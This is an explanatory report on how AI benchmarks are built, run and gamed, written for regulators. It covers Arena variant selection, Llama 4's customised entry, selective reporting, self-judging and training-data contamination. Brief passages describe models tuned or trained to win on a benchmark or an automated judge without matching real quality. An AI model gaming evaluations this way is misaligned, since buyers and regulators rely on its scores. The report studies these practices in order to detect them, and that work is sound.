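# Designing independent, standardised AI evaluations for competition and safety regulation

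## What AI benchmarks are and why regulators need independent ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn to predict text by processing very large collections of writing, code and other material, known as training data. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, a short guide from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues for testing models because researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a model will manage.

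Public bodies depend on these tests more than developers do, because developers also have their own internal tests and usage data. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a regulator cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and works from public scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Yet the firms being tested also write, fund or run many of the tests, and good scores bring them customers and investment. An evaluation is independent if no tested firm, or rival of one, controls its design, conduct or publication.

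### From one question to a rank

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of expert-level questions across many academic subjects. Specialists wrote the questions and submitted them with the correct answers. The organisers first used software to test each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with one exact answer passed this filter only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The models used in the filter were therefore bound to score close to zero on the finished test, whatever their general ability.

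The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI have since refined the benchmark into a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. If the item survived that revision, each new model now answers it within a test set-up, which consists of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the time and the computing budget. Under *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the rulebook of the commercial testing company Artificial Analysis, each model gets one attempt at each HLE-Diamond question, without tools. The model writes a free-text answer, and a second language model marks it right or wrong by comparing it with the specialist's answer. The score is the share of right answers. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

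A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Artificial Analysis bases its main leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, on nine evaluations, one of which, HLE-Diamond, has a weight of 10%. Each correct HLE-Diamond item adds 0.1 percentage points to a model's score on that test, and so 0.01 points to its Index score. Opus 5.5 finished first on the Index with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57, and its four-point lead on HLE-Diamond contributed 0.4 points. With a margin this small, the order of the top two can depend on which tests the company includes and how it weights them.

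The set-up can matter far more than that. Developers let users choose how much computation a model uses to reason before it answers, a setting usually called effort. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the same Index, one point below the maximum-effort score of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores, too, depend on the test protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model.

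HLE-Diamond's questions are also public, which is another weakness. A developer may include them in its training data, deliberately or by accident, which is known as contamination. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Evaluators usually guard against this by using held-out items, which they keep from developers. In the October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, 60% of the index by weight relied on private test sets or held-out answers, the first time that private material made up the majority.

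### Who makes and runs evaluations

The item in this example passed through a specialist author, a non-profit, a data company and a commercial leaderboard before it affected anyone's rank. Such a mix is common, and the organisations involved fall into roughly six kinds.

- Developers test their own models and publish scores when they release them. They also invite outsiders in. OpenAI describes three such arrangements: independent evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts.
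- Universities design many of the best-known benchmarks. Stanford's HELM, for example, scores models on several measures under a common procedure.
- Commercial leaderboards include Artificial Analysis and Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers.
- Non-profits such as METR examine the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". That makes METR an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator working inside a company with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that they fell short of the access its chief executive had promised.
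- Government institutes run tests and write guidance. Ten members, including the United Kingdom, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- Assurance firms check other companies' systems and claims for a fee. Accenture, a consulting company, now works with Anthropic as an evaluator.

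A long list of participants does not mean that influence is evenly spread. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, tried to measure how concentrated it is. They took 418 models from a Stanford catalogue and a public registry of 248 benchmarks, of which 134 met their conditions for openness. Each benchmark received an influence weight:

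influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

Stars are bookmarks that programmers leave on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers divided each benchmark's weight equally among its authors' institutions, then added up each institution's share to get what they call its benchmark authority. Of the 424 institutions, the top one held about 31% of all benchmark authority and the top three held about 49%. By comparison, the most prolific producer of models accounted for about 17% of models. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks.

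The headline comparison, 31% against 17%, is weaker than it looks because it conflicts with the paper's own Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which competition authorities use to gauge concentration. A single share of 31% would add about 0.096 to that sum, yet the paper gives a total of 0.042 in one place and 0.020 in another. With a total of 0.042, no institution can hold more than about 20%, and with 0.020 the limit is about 14%. If either total is right, benchmark authority might be barely more concentrated than model production, or even less concentrated. The paper's Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality and values near 1 mean that one party holds almost everything, is also inconsistent, at 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in the table of robustness checks.

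The study also has lesser weaknesses. The researchers had a Google language model infer each author's institution from the paper's title and year, and did not merge variant names. Google is the best-connected institution in their network, and Google.org partly funded the work, although the paper states that the funders had no role in it. The authority measure also reflects attention more than use, and only three of the benchmarks it ranks highest are among HELM's core tests. The study still supports the modest finding that a small group of institutions, including technology companies, draws much of the attention that benchmarks receive.

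Cebrian and colleagues see concentration as partly useful, because a few widely used tests make results comparable. They also built a simple simulation in which evaluators either publish a new benchmark or pick an existing one, with popular ones attracting more users. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one came to dominate, however strongly the simulated evaluators avoided overused ones. Even a small inflow of new benchmarks ended that dominance. The popularity effect is an assumption of the model, so the result is weak evidence about the real world. It still suggests that a public body worried about one dominant test would do better to commission new ones than to discourage reuse.

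### Four public uses of scores

Public bodies use, or could use, test scores to decide whether a model is safe enough, judge how strongly firms compete, check advertising claims and choose what to buy. The law has moved furthest on safety. The EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. It also sets requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes as benchmarking that decides whether a model may reach the market. But the Act prescribes no specific benchmark, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out, so somebody still has to choose the test. California and dozens of countries also want compulsory audits of AI, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

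The October 2026 result, Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 58, shows why one number cannot serve all four purposes.

A safety regulator wants to know whether a determined user could get serious help with something like a cyberattack. An average score across office work, coding, science and general knowledge is little help in judging that. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Suitable tests may not exist yet. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), existing benchmarks deal mainly with performance and basic capabilities, and neglect much of what the EU's safety rules cover. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that when regulators rely on a benchmark, a model can win approval on a test that has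 become too easy or that its developer has learned to game, while its real risks differ from what the score implies.

A competition authority would ask whether customers have real alternatives. One possible alternative is open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run themselves. The best of them trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the Index and by 12 on the new one. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public; counting only models that anyone could download at the time, the gap was 26 points. An authority that tracked this gap across both versions could easily mistake a change in the test for a weakening of competition. It needs a measure that stays comparable over time, along with evidence on prices and on how easily customers switch.

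Suppose a seller advertises the same model as "the highest-scoring". The model scored 58 at maximum effort, at a cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98. Anyone checking the advertisement has to test the version and settings that customers get for the advertised price.

A government department buying software has the narrower task of finding a product that does its work well enough for the money. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at about an eighth of Opus 5.5's cost per task. If the department's work is answering questions from long documents, the overall rank may even be misleading, because a different model, Muse Wonder Full, led the Index's test of that skill. The department's best evidence is a trial on documents like its own.

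### Independence and standardisation

A standardised evaluation tests every model under the same written rules, which makes the results comparable. Independence protects the results from interested parties, and an evaluation can have either property without the other.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide outside scrutiny without standardisation. Anthropic sets out its own case about the dangers of its models, and METR assesses that case. Another company might argue from different tests and safeguards, so favourable reviews of both would not show which company's models were safer. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Earlier that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*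 that consistent practices for benchmark testing "are only beginning to emerge".

By contrast, FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the Index, is standardised but does not meet the definition of independence. Artificial Analysis runs every model three times on each of its 132 programming tasks, using the same software. But the benchmark belongs to Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, as Anthropic and OpenAI also do. A rival of the tested firms therefore chose the tasks. Cognition keeps them private, which guards against contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection favours anyone. Nothing here shows that Cognition tilted a score.

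An evaluator with no ties to the tested firm may still not be independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgement and publish freely, has the means to run and repeat the tests, and can sustain its work over time. They add that pressure can come from whoever supplies the computing power, data or model access, as well as from developers. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by the government institutes, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show that Kenya ran the models itself or could have repeated the test alone. Adan and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects, where evaluators who controlled the design but not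 the computing power, data or model access were never more than partly independent. They relied on documents, so they may have missed work that nobody wrote up. Anyone commissioning an evaluation can check whether the evaluator could run it again next year if a supplier withdrew.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, aims for both properties (NIST, 2026). The agency acts as a neutral host, tests models on unreleased data, applies the same metrics to all of them and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results for one model. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can decline to submit its model.

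## Checking what a firm gains from controlling a benchmark

A firm can gain from a benchmark in six main ways. It can influence the choice of items, see them before the test, enter many versions of a model and publish the best, collect more user data from a leaderboard than its rivals do, report only the benchmarks on which it does well, or use its own model to mark the answers. None of these requires anyone to falsify a score. An investigator has to establish which of these things the firm was able to do, and then estimate how many points they added to its score.

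### Choosing the items

Suppose a benchmark has two halves, coding and law. Firm A's model gets 80% of the coding items and 60% of the law items right, while its rival's model gets 60% and 80%. With equal weights, both models score 70. If Firm A persuades the benchmark's makers to raise coding's weight to 60%, its model scores 72 and the rival's 68, although neither model has changed.

*The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, contains a formal model of the incentive to do this. It starts from an equation for the score:

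score = quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Quality is what buyers and regulators want to know about. Bias is any predictable gap between quality and the score, for example from contamination. Noise is random error, which matters less when validity is high, meaning that the items separate the leading models well. Each item has a weight, and a firm can spend effort on shifting it:

weight = original weight + susceptibility × effort × advantage

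Advantage marks whether an item suits the firm, and susceptibility is how easily the benchmark's makers yield to the firm. Leaving an item out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Esposito and Zhang suspect that this quiet selection of items is the more common form of capture, meaning tested firms' influence over the body or rules that test them.

Each extra unit of effort that a firm puts into influencing a benchmark adds points to its score, and each point brings a reward in sales, reputation or permission to enter a market. The firm keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. If a regulator starts to rely on the score, the stakes rise because each point is worth more, so the firm puts in more effort and the benchmark ends up more distorted.

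The proof has a gap. In the paper's equations, the weights affect only validity, and validity affects only the noise, which averages out to zero, so shifting the weights would not raise a firm's expected score. The argument needs the further assumption that putting heavier weights on favourable items increases the bias. The coding and law example shows why this assumption is reasonable.

A simple case shows the size of the effect under that assumption. Let the bias equal susceptibility × effort × *k*, where *k* is the number of points the firm gains per unit of weight shifted. Let each point be worth *r*, and let effort cost *c* × effort² ÷ 2. The firm's best choice of effort is *r* × susceptibility × *k* ÷ *c*, and the resulting bias is *r* × susceptibility² × *k*² ÷ *c*. Doubling the stakes, *r*, doubles the bias, while halving the susceptibility cuts it to a quarter. The exact proportions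 depend on the assumed cost curve, but a regulator still has good reason to secure the choice of items before attaching consequences to a benchmark. It should also expect the most pressure from firms just below any pass mark, because the next point is worth most to them.

All of this is theory. Esposito and Zhang also present data on more than 1,000 professionals who work through micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. They earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that hard items are expensive to write, but it is not evidence of whether firms influence benchmarks. Micro1 would also benefit if public bodies spent more on expert-written items.

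An investigator would ask for every candidate item, including the rejected ones, with a record of who proposed it and why the makers kept or dropped it. The investigator would then recalculate the ranking without the items that the firm wrote, paid for or suggested, and again under other defensible weights. If the firm leads only on its own items, that justifies more questions but doesn't prove that the benchmark was tilted in its favour, since a firm may be strongest in the field where it has the most expertise.

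### Seeing the items early

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI used its FrontierMath results to promote the o3 model in December 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, which draws on press reports, OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 release. OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train the model on the problems.

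OpenAI could probably see at least some of the problems, since a promise not to train on them would otherwise make little sense. There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke the promise, or that its score would have been lower without access. The score may have been accurate, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in calling the arrangement a scandal that "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The harm was that outsiders could not tell whether the score was accurate, and people reading the o3 announcement did not know they had a reason to question it.

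The promise also had gaps. Without training on the benchmark itself, a firm that has seen the items can collect similar problems and train on those, or try several candidate models and release the one that does best.

The useful evidence is therefore mostly paperwork: the contract, the dates on which the firm received items, the names of staff who opened them, and the dates of each training run. An investigator can then compare the firm's score on the items it saw with its score on similar held-out items. With too few items, this comparison can detect only a large advantage. For example, if a model's true score is 25% and there are only 50 held-out items, chance alone typically moves the result by about six percentage points. Statistical methods for finding benchmark items in training data can provide further evidence.

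Esposito and Zhang's model also deals with secrecy. In it, a benchmark's validity next year equals whatever survives of this year's validity plus whatever its makers renew:

next validity = (1 − decay) × current validity + renewal

Publishing a benchmark's items speeds up its decay, because developers can then train on them or tune their models to them. Publishing its procedures improves renewal by making its makers more accountable. These procedures include who governs the benchmark, how its makers recruit experts and check for contamination, and when they retire old items. The best arrangement is therefore to keep the items secret and publish the procedures.

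That conclusion is sensible, but the equations do not test it, because each step follows from the researchers' assumptions about whether an effect is positive or negative. The model leaves out the benefits of publishing test items, such as letting outsiders find wrong answers or a skewed selection. It also leaves out the possibility that developers could learn what to practise from published procedures. A commissioner who keeps the items secret still needs a trusted outsider to inspect them.

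### Entering many variants and publishing the best

The Arena leaderboard went by the name Chatbot Arena in early 2025, and its operators called themselves LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert these votes, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports players:

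chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of battles. A lead of 10 points means 51.4%.

Every score contains noise because it is based on a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

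Suppose a firm privately enters ten copies of the same model under different names and publishes only the highest score. On a normal curve, each copy has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.50 standard deviations above the average, so all ten stay below that level about half the time (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). The median of the highest score is therefore 1.50 standard deviations above the average, and its mean is slightly higher, at 1.54. With 3,000 votes per copy, one standard deviation is 6.3 points, so the firm gains about 10 points on average even though the copies are identical. The gain is about 3.6 points with two copies and 14 with fifty.

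Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers were doing something like this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined public and private records of about two million battles with leaderboard histories covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The published records left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each one who they were. They chose questions likely to end in ties, and the leaderboard discards votes where a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking.

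They traced 64 private models on the main leaderboard to ten organisations but could not trace another 14. The table also includes models from a smaller sample of the separate image-understanding leaderboard.

| Developer | Private models found | Highest share of one day's battles for any one model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 43 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| Cohere | 6 | 10.9% |
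| OpenAI | 3 | 34.0% |
| Nvidia | 2 | 13.3% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Reka | 1 | 3.3% |

Meta had 27 models on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, entered its models for this study.

Asking a model who made it sometimes gives a wrong answer. Several of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The researchers recognised those models from their names, but could have missed similar mistakes elsewhere in the list. Meta's total is so far above the others that it would still be the highest after correcting a few errors. The three-month window also included the run-up to a major Meta release, so other firms may have tested just as heavily at other times.

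#### The disputed 100 points

The best-known number in the study, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew scores for imaginary models from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 points, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from one to fifty. The technology news site The Decoder nevertheless reported the gain as the result of controlled experiments.

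The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how widely the imaginary models differ, as the operators correctly objected in *Feedback on Figure 7*. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the standard deviation has to be about 65 points, ten times the measurement noise. The revised version of the study is also inconsistent about the gain. Its main text still gives about 100 points for ten variants, while an appendix gives 50 points for twenty, but the best of twenty draws from the same distribution cannot, on average, gain less than the best of ten.

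LMArena and its critics give similar estimates of the gain from testing identical copies of a model. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case, but uses an approximation that overstates the average. The exact calculation gives about 14.

The researchers also ran a live test in March 2025. They entered two copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

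LMArena replied that the gap between the first pair's scores was due to chance, because the scores had wide margins of error, ±27 points for one and roughly ±20 for the other. If those are the usual 95% margins, chance would typically produce a difference of about 17 points. But noise that large also supports the researchers' case, because a firm with many entries can exploit it. With about 12 points of noise per copy, the best of ten copies would gain around 18 points, enough to pass several competitors in that part of the table.

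Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, and the two sides disagree about what counts as bias. Singh and colleagues include real quality differences in their formula and conclude that the bias never disappears, however many votes come in. The operators say that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. They are right about accuracy, because if one variant really does please users more, its higher score is correct. Choosing among variants still raises a fairness problem, since a rival with one entry can't do it. The score is also useful to buyers only if they can get the variant that earned it.

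#### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to suit human preferences and was not the version that the public could download. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's April 2025 statement, which said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles and added the public version of Maverick. The Decoder reported that this version did much worse, and Meta acknowledged that it had optimised the earlier entry.

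The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one unnamed developer tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that took second place, and the number matches Meta's. It remains an inference that the customised version was the winner among those 27. It is unknown how much of its lead came from selection, customisation or luck. It is also unclear whether Meta meant to mislead anyone, since the entry included the word "Experimental".

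#### What the operators changed

LMArena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured large firms. It said that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that multiple variants were allowed. The earlier rules evidently left this unclear, and a firm that did not think to ask would have been at a disadvantage. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only after they complained, in November 2024, that the site was showing their model too rarely.

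The rules then changed in stages. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developer had tested more than ten variants at once, to stay until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a "preliminary" tag began to cover any model that had first appeared anonymously. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, version of 30 April) adds a rule that addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public release will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

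Those rules include neither of Singh and colleagues' two main demands, a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap on private variants. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. The same is true of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version. It no longer refers explicitly to showing new and leading models more often, and mentions only "adjustments" to how often each model appears.

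New votes reduce the luck in a score selected as the best of several, but more slowly than LMArena implies when it says this "quickly goes to zero". Suppose the highest of ten scores is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes. If the operators add 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the excess falls to 6 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 27,000 new votes. If the operators discarded the earlier votes instead, the excess would disappear at once. The rules do not specify whether the operators keep or discard the earlier votes. They also allow a score after as few as 1,000 votes, when the noise is about 11 points and the highest of ten scores is about 17 points too high.

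The firms Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations, according to Sacra's investment research piece *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*. Arena therefore now has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive.

An investigator would ask the leaderboard's operators for every private entry by the firm and its score, including entries the firm withdrew. If they refuse, the investigator can compare each model's score from before release with its score from new votes only, because a model that won partly by luck should score lower when new voters judge it. A single model is weak evidence, since two scores based on 3,000 votes each commonly differ by 9 points through chance. Over twenty releases, chance accounts for only about 2 points of the average difference, so a consistent drop of 10 points would be hard to explain innocently.

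### Receiving more of the users' data

Each battle also sends a user's request to two developers' models. A developer that runs its own model can record every request the model receives. A developer whose model is hosted by another company may have to ask the leaderboard for a sample, which LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limits to 20% of the votes. A developer can use these requests to learn what future voters are likely to ask.

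Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. Eighty-three open-weight models shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8% as an earlier version of the study implied. The disagreement is mostly over definitions, since the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

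A firm gets a larger share of requests if it has more variants, if they appear more often and if they are retired more slowly. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The right-hand column of the table above shows how unevenly the site displayed different models. One of Google's private models appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers collected on a single day. These daily peaks are rough and have the same problem that the study describes, because each is the highest of many noisy daily measurements and firms with more models on the site had more chances of a high peak. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

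The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by March and April 2025, although the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired. The share was modestly lower for proprietary models (about 80%) than for open-weight (88%) and open-source (89%) models.

Retiring models can also distort the ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula compares models that never met through opponents they have in common, which works only if voters' requests stay roughly the same. But the requests changed over time. Russian requests, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired before then keeps a score based on the old mixture. In a simulation with four invented models and 2,000 battles, retiring one model halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final order. The simulation shows that this can happen,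 but it doesn't measure how often it did.

To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training mixture. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. The paper's summary reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% improvement. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the extra data had not made them better overall.

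LMArena answered that ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of requests and no human voters, is not Arena. The researchers point out that the two rankings correlate at 98.6%, but that figure comes from models trained in many different ways and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's requests. Such a model could learn to score well with the automated judge without pleasing people to the same degree. The experiment is strong evidence that training on such data helps on similar requests, but weaker evidence of how many points it would add on the live leaderboard.

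No one has shown that OpenAI or Google trained on the requests they received, though the researchers call it likely. An investigator could settle the matter by asking the leaderboard how many requests it sent each firm, and asking each firm whether it trained on those requests or imitations of them. The requests are more valuable because some recur. Of those that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The 2026 rules still provide for sharing conversations with developers who test unreleased models, "to help them improve their models".

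Cohere led the study and competes with the firms it criticises, so the study does not meet this field's usual standard of independence. The researchers disclose this conflict of interest, and several work at universities. The conflict is a reason to check their numbers, and the 100-point claim fails that check. The counts of private models and the unequal data shares are much better supported, partly because the operators, in their reply, dispute how to interpret them more than whether they are broadly right.

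### Reporting only the favourable benchmarks

A developer that announces a new model usually chooses which scores to include, and this choice can make the model look much better than it is even if every score is true. If two models are equally good, and each is as likely as the other to lead on any of twenty benchmarks, a given firm has a 99.4% chance of leading on at least five. Either firm can therefore nearly always publish a table of five benchmarks on which its model leads. A weaker model, with only a 30% chance of leading on each benchmark, can still do this about 76% of the time. Real benchmarks overlap in what they test, so these exact chances would not hold, but leading on five benchmarks that the firm itself selected is still poor evidence that its model is better.

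A firm can go further and use a different version of its model for each benchmark, so that no single model achieved all the reported scores. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that this happened with Llama 4. The results "were fudged a little bit", he told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. It is unusual for a senior insider to say this so directly, although he was leaving the company on bad terms at the time. In the quoted remark, he does not say which benchmarks were affected or how much the scores changed.

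The basic check is to compare the firm's last few announcements to see which benchmarks it dropped and whether it was falling behind competitors on them. There can be innocent reasons, such as a test becoming too easy, and readers lose nothing when a firm drops a benchmark on which every leading model scores 98%. So the investigator should run the missing benchmarks, or ask for the firm's internal log of every evaluation it ran before release. The log should give the exact model version and test set-up for each score, so that the investigator can see whether two rows in an announcement come from different versions.

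### Marking answers with the firm's own model

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge because human judges are slow and expensive. If the judge comes from one of the tested firms, it may favour answers that resemble its own in style, length or choice of arguments. Singh and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found various biases in model judges, but they do not measure how far judges favour their makers' products. Their own ArenaHard test avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, because an OpenAI model compared a Cohere model with a Meta one.

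The scope for favouritism depends on the task. Each item in HLE-Diamond has a specialist's answer to match, so a biased judge could be generous with a near miss but could do little to favour a plainly wrong number. Judging which of two essays is more helpful depends far more on taste.

An investigator can test whether a firm's judge favours its own model by giving the same answers to several judges. Suppose Firm A's judge prefers A's answers to B's in 58% of pairs. A's answers may simply be better, so the investigator asks human experts, who do not know which firm wrote what, to compare the same pairs. Suppose they prefer A's answers in 50%. The 8-point gap could still come from a preference that many judges share, such as one for long answers, if A's model writes at length. The investigator therefore also tries a judge from an unrelated firm. If that judge prefers A's answers in 57% of pairs,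 a shared preference for A's style explains nearly all of the gap. If it prefers them in 51%, A's judge probably favours A.

To make this more reliable, the investigator should show each pair of answers in both orders, in case a judge tends to pick whichever comes first, and remove any text in which a model identifies itself. The investigator should also ask whether the firm used the same judge during training. A model trained for months to score well with one judge will do so even if that judge isn't biased towards the firm's models, and switching to a judge not used in training would reveal this advantage too.

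### The case for letting developers build tests

There are good arguments for keeping developers involved. Writing an item that separates the best models requires deep knowledge of the subject and of how such models fail, and developers employ many of the people who have both. They also have the money to fund benchmarks. In Esposito and Zhang's model, whoever builds a benchmark captures only part of its value to society, so the market produces too few good ones. A developer that pays for a benchmark helps fill that gap. Whatever one thinks of the secrecy around FrontierMath, OpenAI's money helped produce a difficult test that other people could use.

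Developers can also point out that outsiders are free to repeat their tests. A matching score from an outside laboratory counts in the developer's favour, but it answers only some of the concerns in this section. A repeat on the public model will expose a misreported number, a lucky result or a switch of models, as happened when LMArena tested the ordinary version of Maverick. However, even an honest and careful repeat would reproduce a score inflated by a favourable choice of items, because the outsider uses the same ones. It would also reproduce a score inflated by training on those items, by a judge that favours its maker, or by leaving out other benchmarks that the firm ran.

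A more demanding check is to have people with no stake in the result write new items to the same specification, and to use a different judge to mark the answers. If the developer's model keeps its rank, the firm's role in the original benchmark probably made little difference. If it falls well behind rivals it used to beat, the investigator knows which records to ask for next. Developers can still pay for this work and suggest items, provided that somebody else chooses the items and publishes the result, whatever it is.

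## Detecting benchmark items in training data

An investigator needs to know whether a benchmark's items were in a model's training data and, if so, how many points they added to its score. Most detection methods show only whether the items were there.

Benchmark items can enter a language model's training data at any stage of training. Developers first pre-train a base model on the largest collection of text, then post-train it on smaller collections of worked examples and practice tasks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways items get in: web crawlers copy a benchmark's own files, blogs and teaching materials repeat its items, post-training collections include similar questions, and some developers add the items on purpose.

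### Forms of overlap

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, includes one about James, who writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). A model could have met this problem, or something close to it, in several ways:

- A verbatim copy has the same words, usually with the answer. A model that has memorised it can answer 624 without doing any arithmetic.
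- A paraphrase or translation has different words but the same answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items lifted a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.
- A developer can create synthetic data from the item by asking another model for fifty problems like the one about James, with new names and numbers. A developer that buys such data may not know where it came from.
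- Training on tasks of the same format uses arithmetic stories that people wrote independently of the test. This is usually legitimate, and GSM8K has a separate training set for the purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the name "benchmaxxing" for taking it to extremes, when a developer tunes a model so closely to one benchmark that the score stops reflecting wider ability.
- A model with web access may find the answer during the test, even if its training data was clean. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that merely identify the benchmark from pages that discuss the question and pages that give both question and answer. Looking things up is legitimate in a test of research skills, but copying from the benchmark's answer sheet is not.

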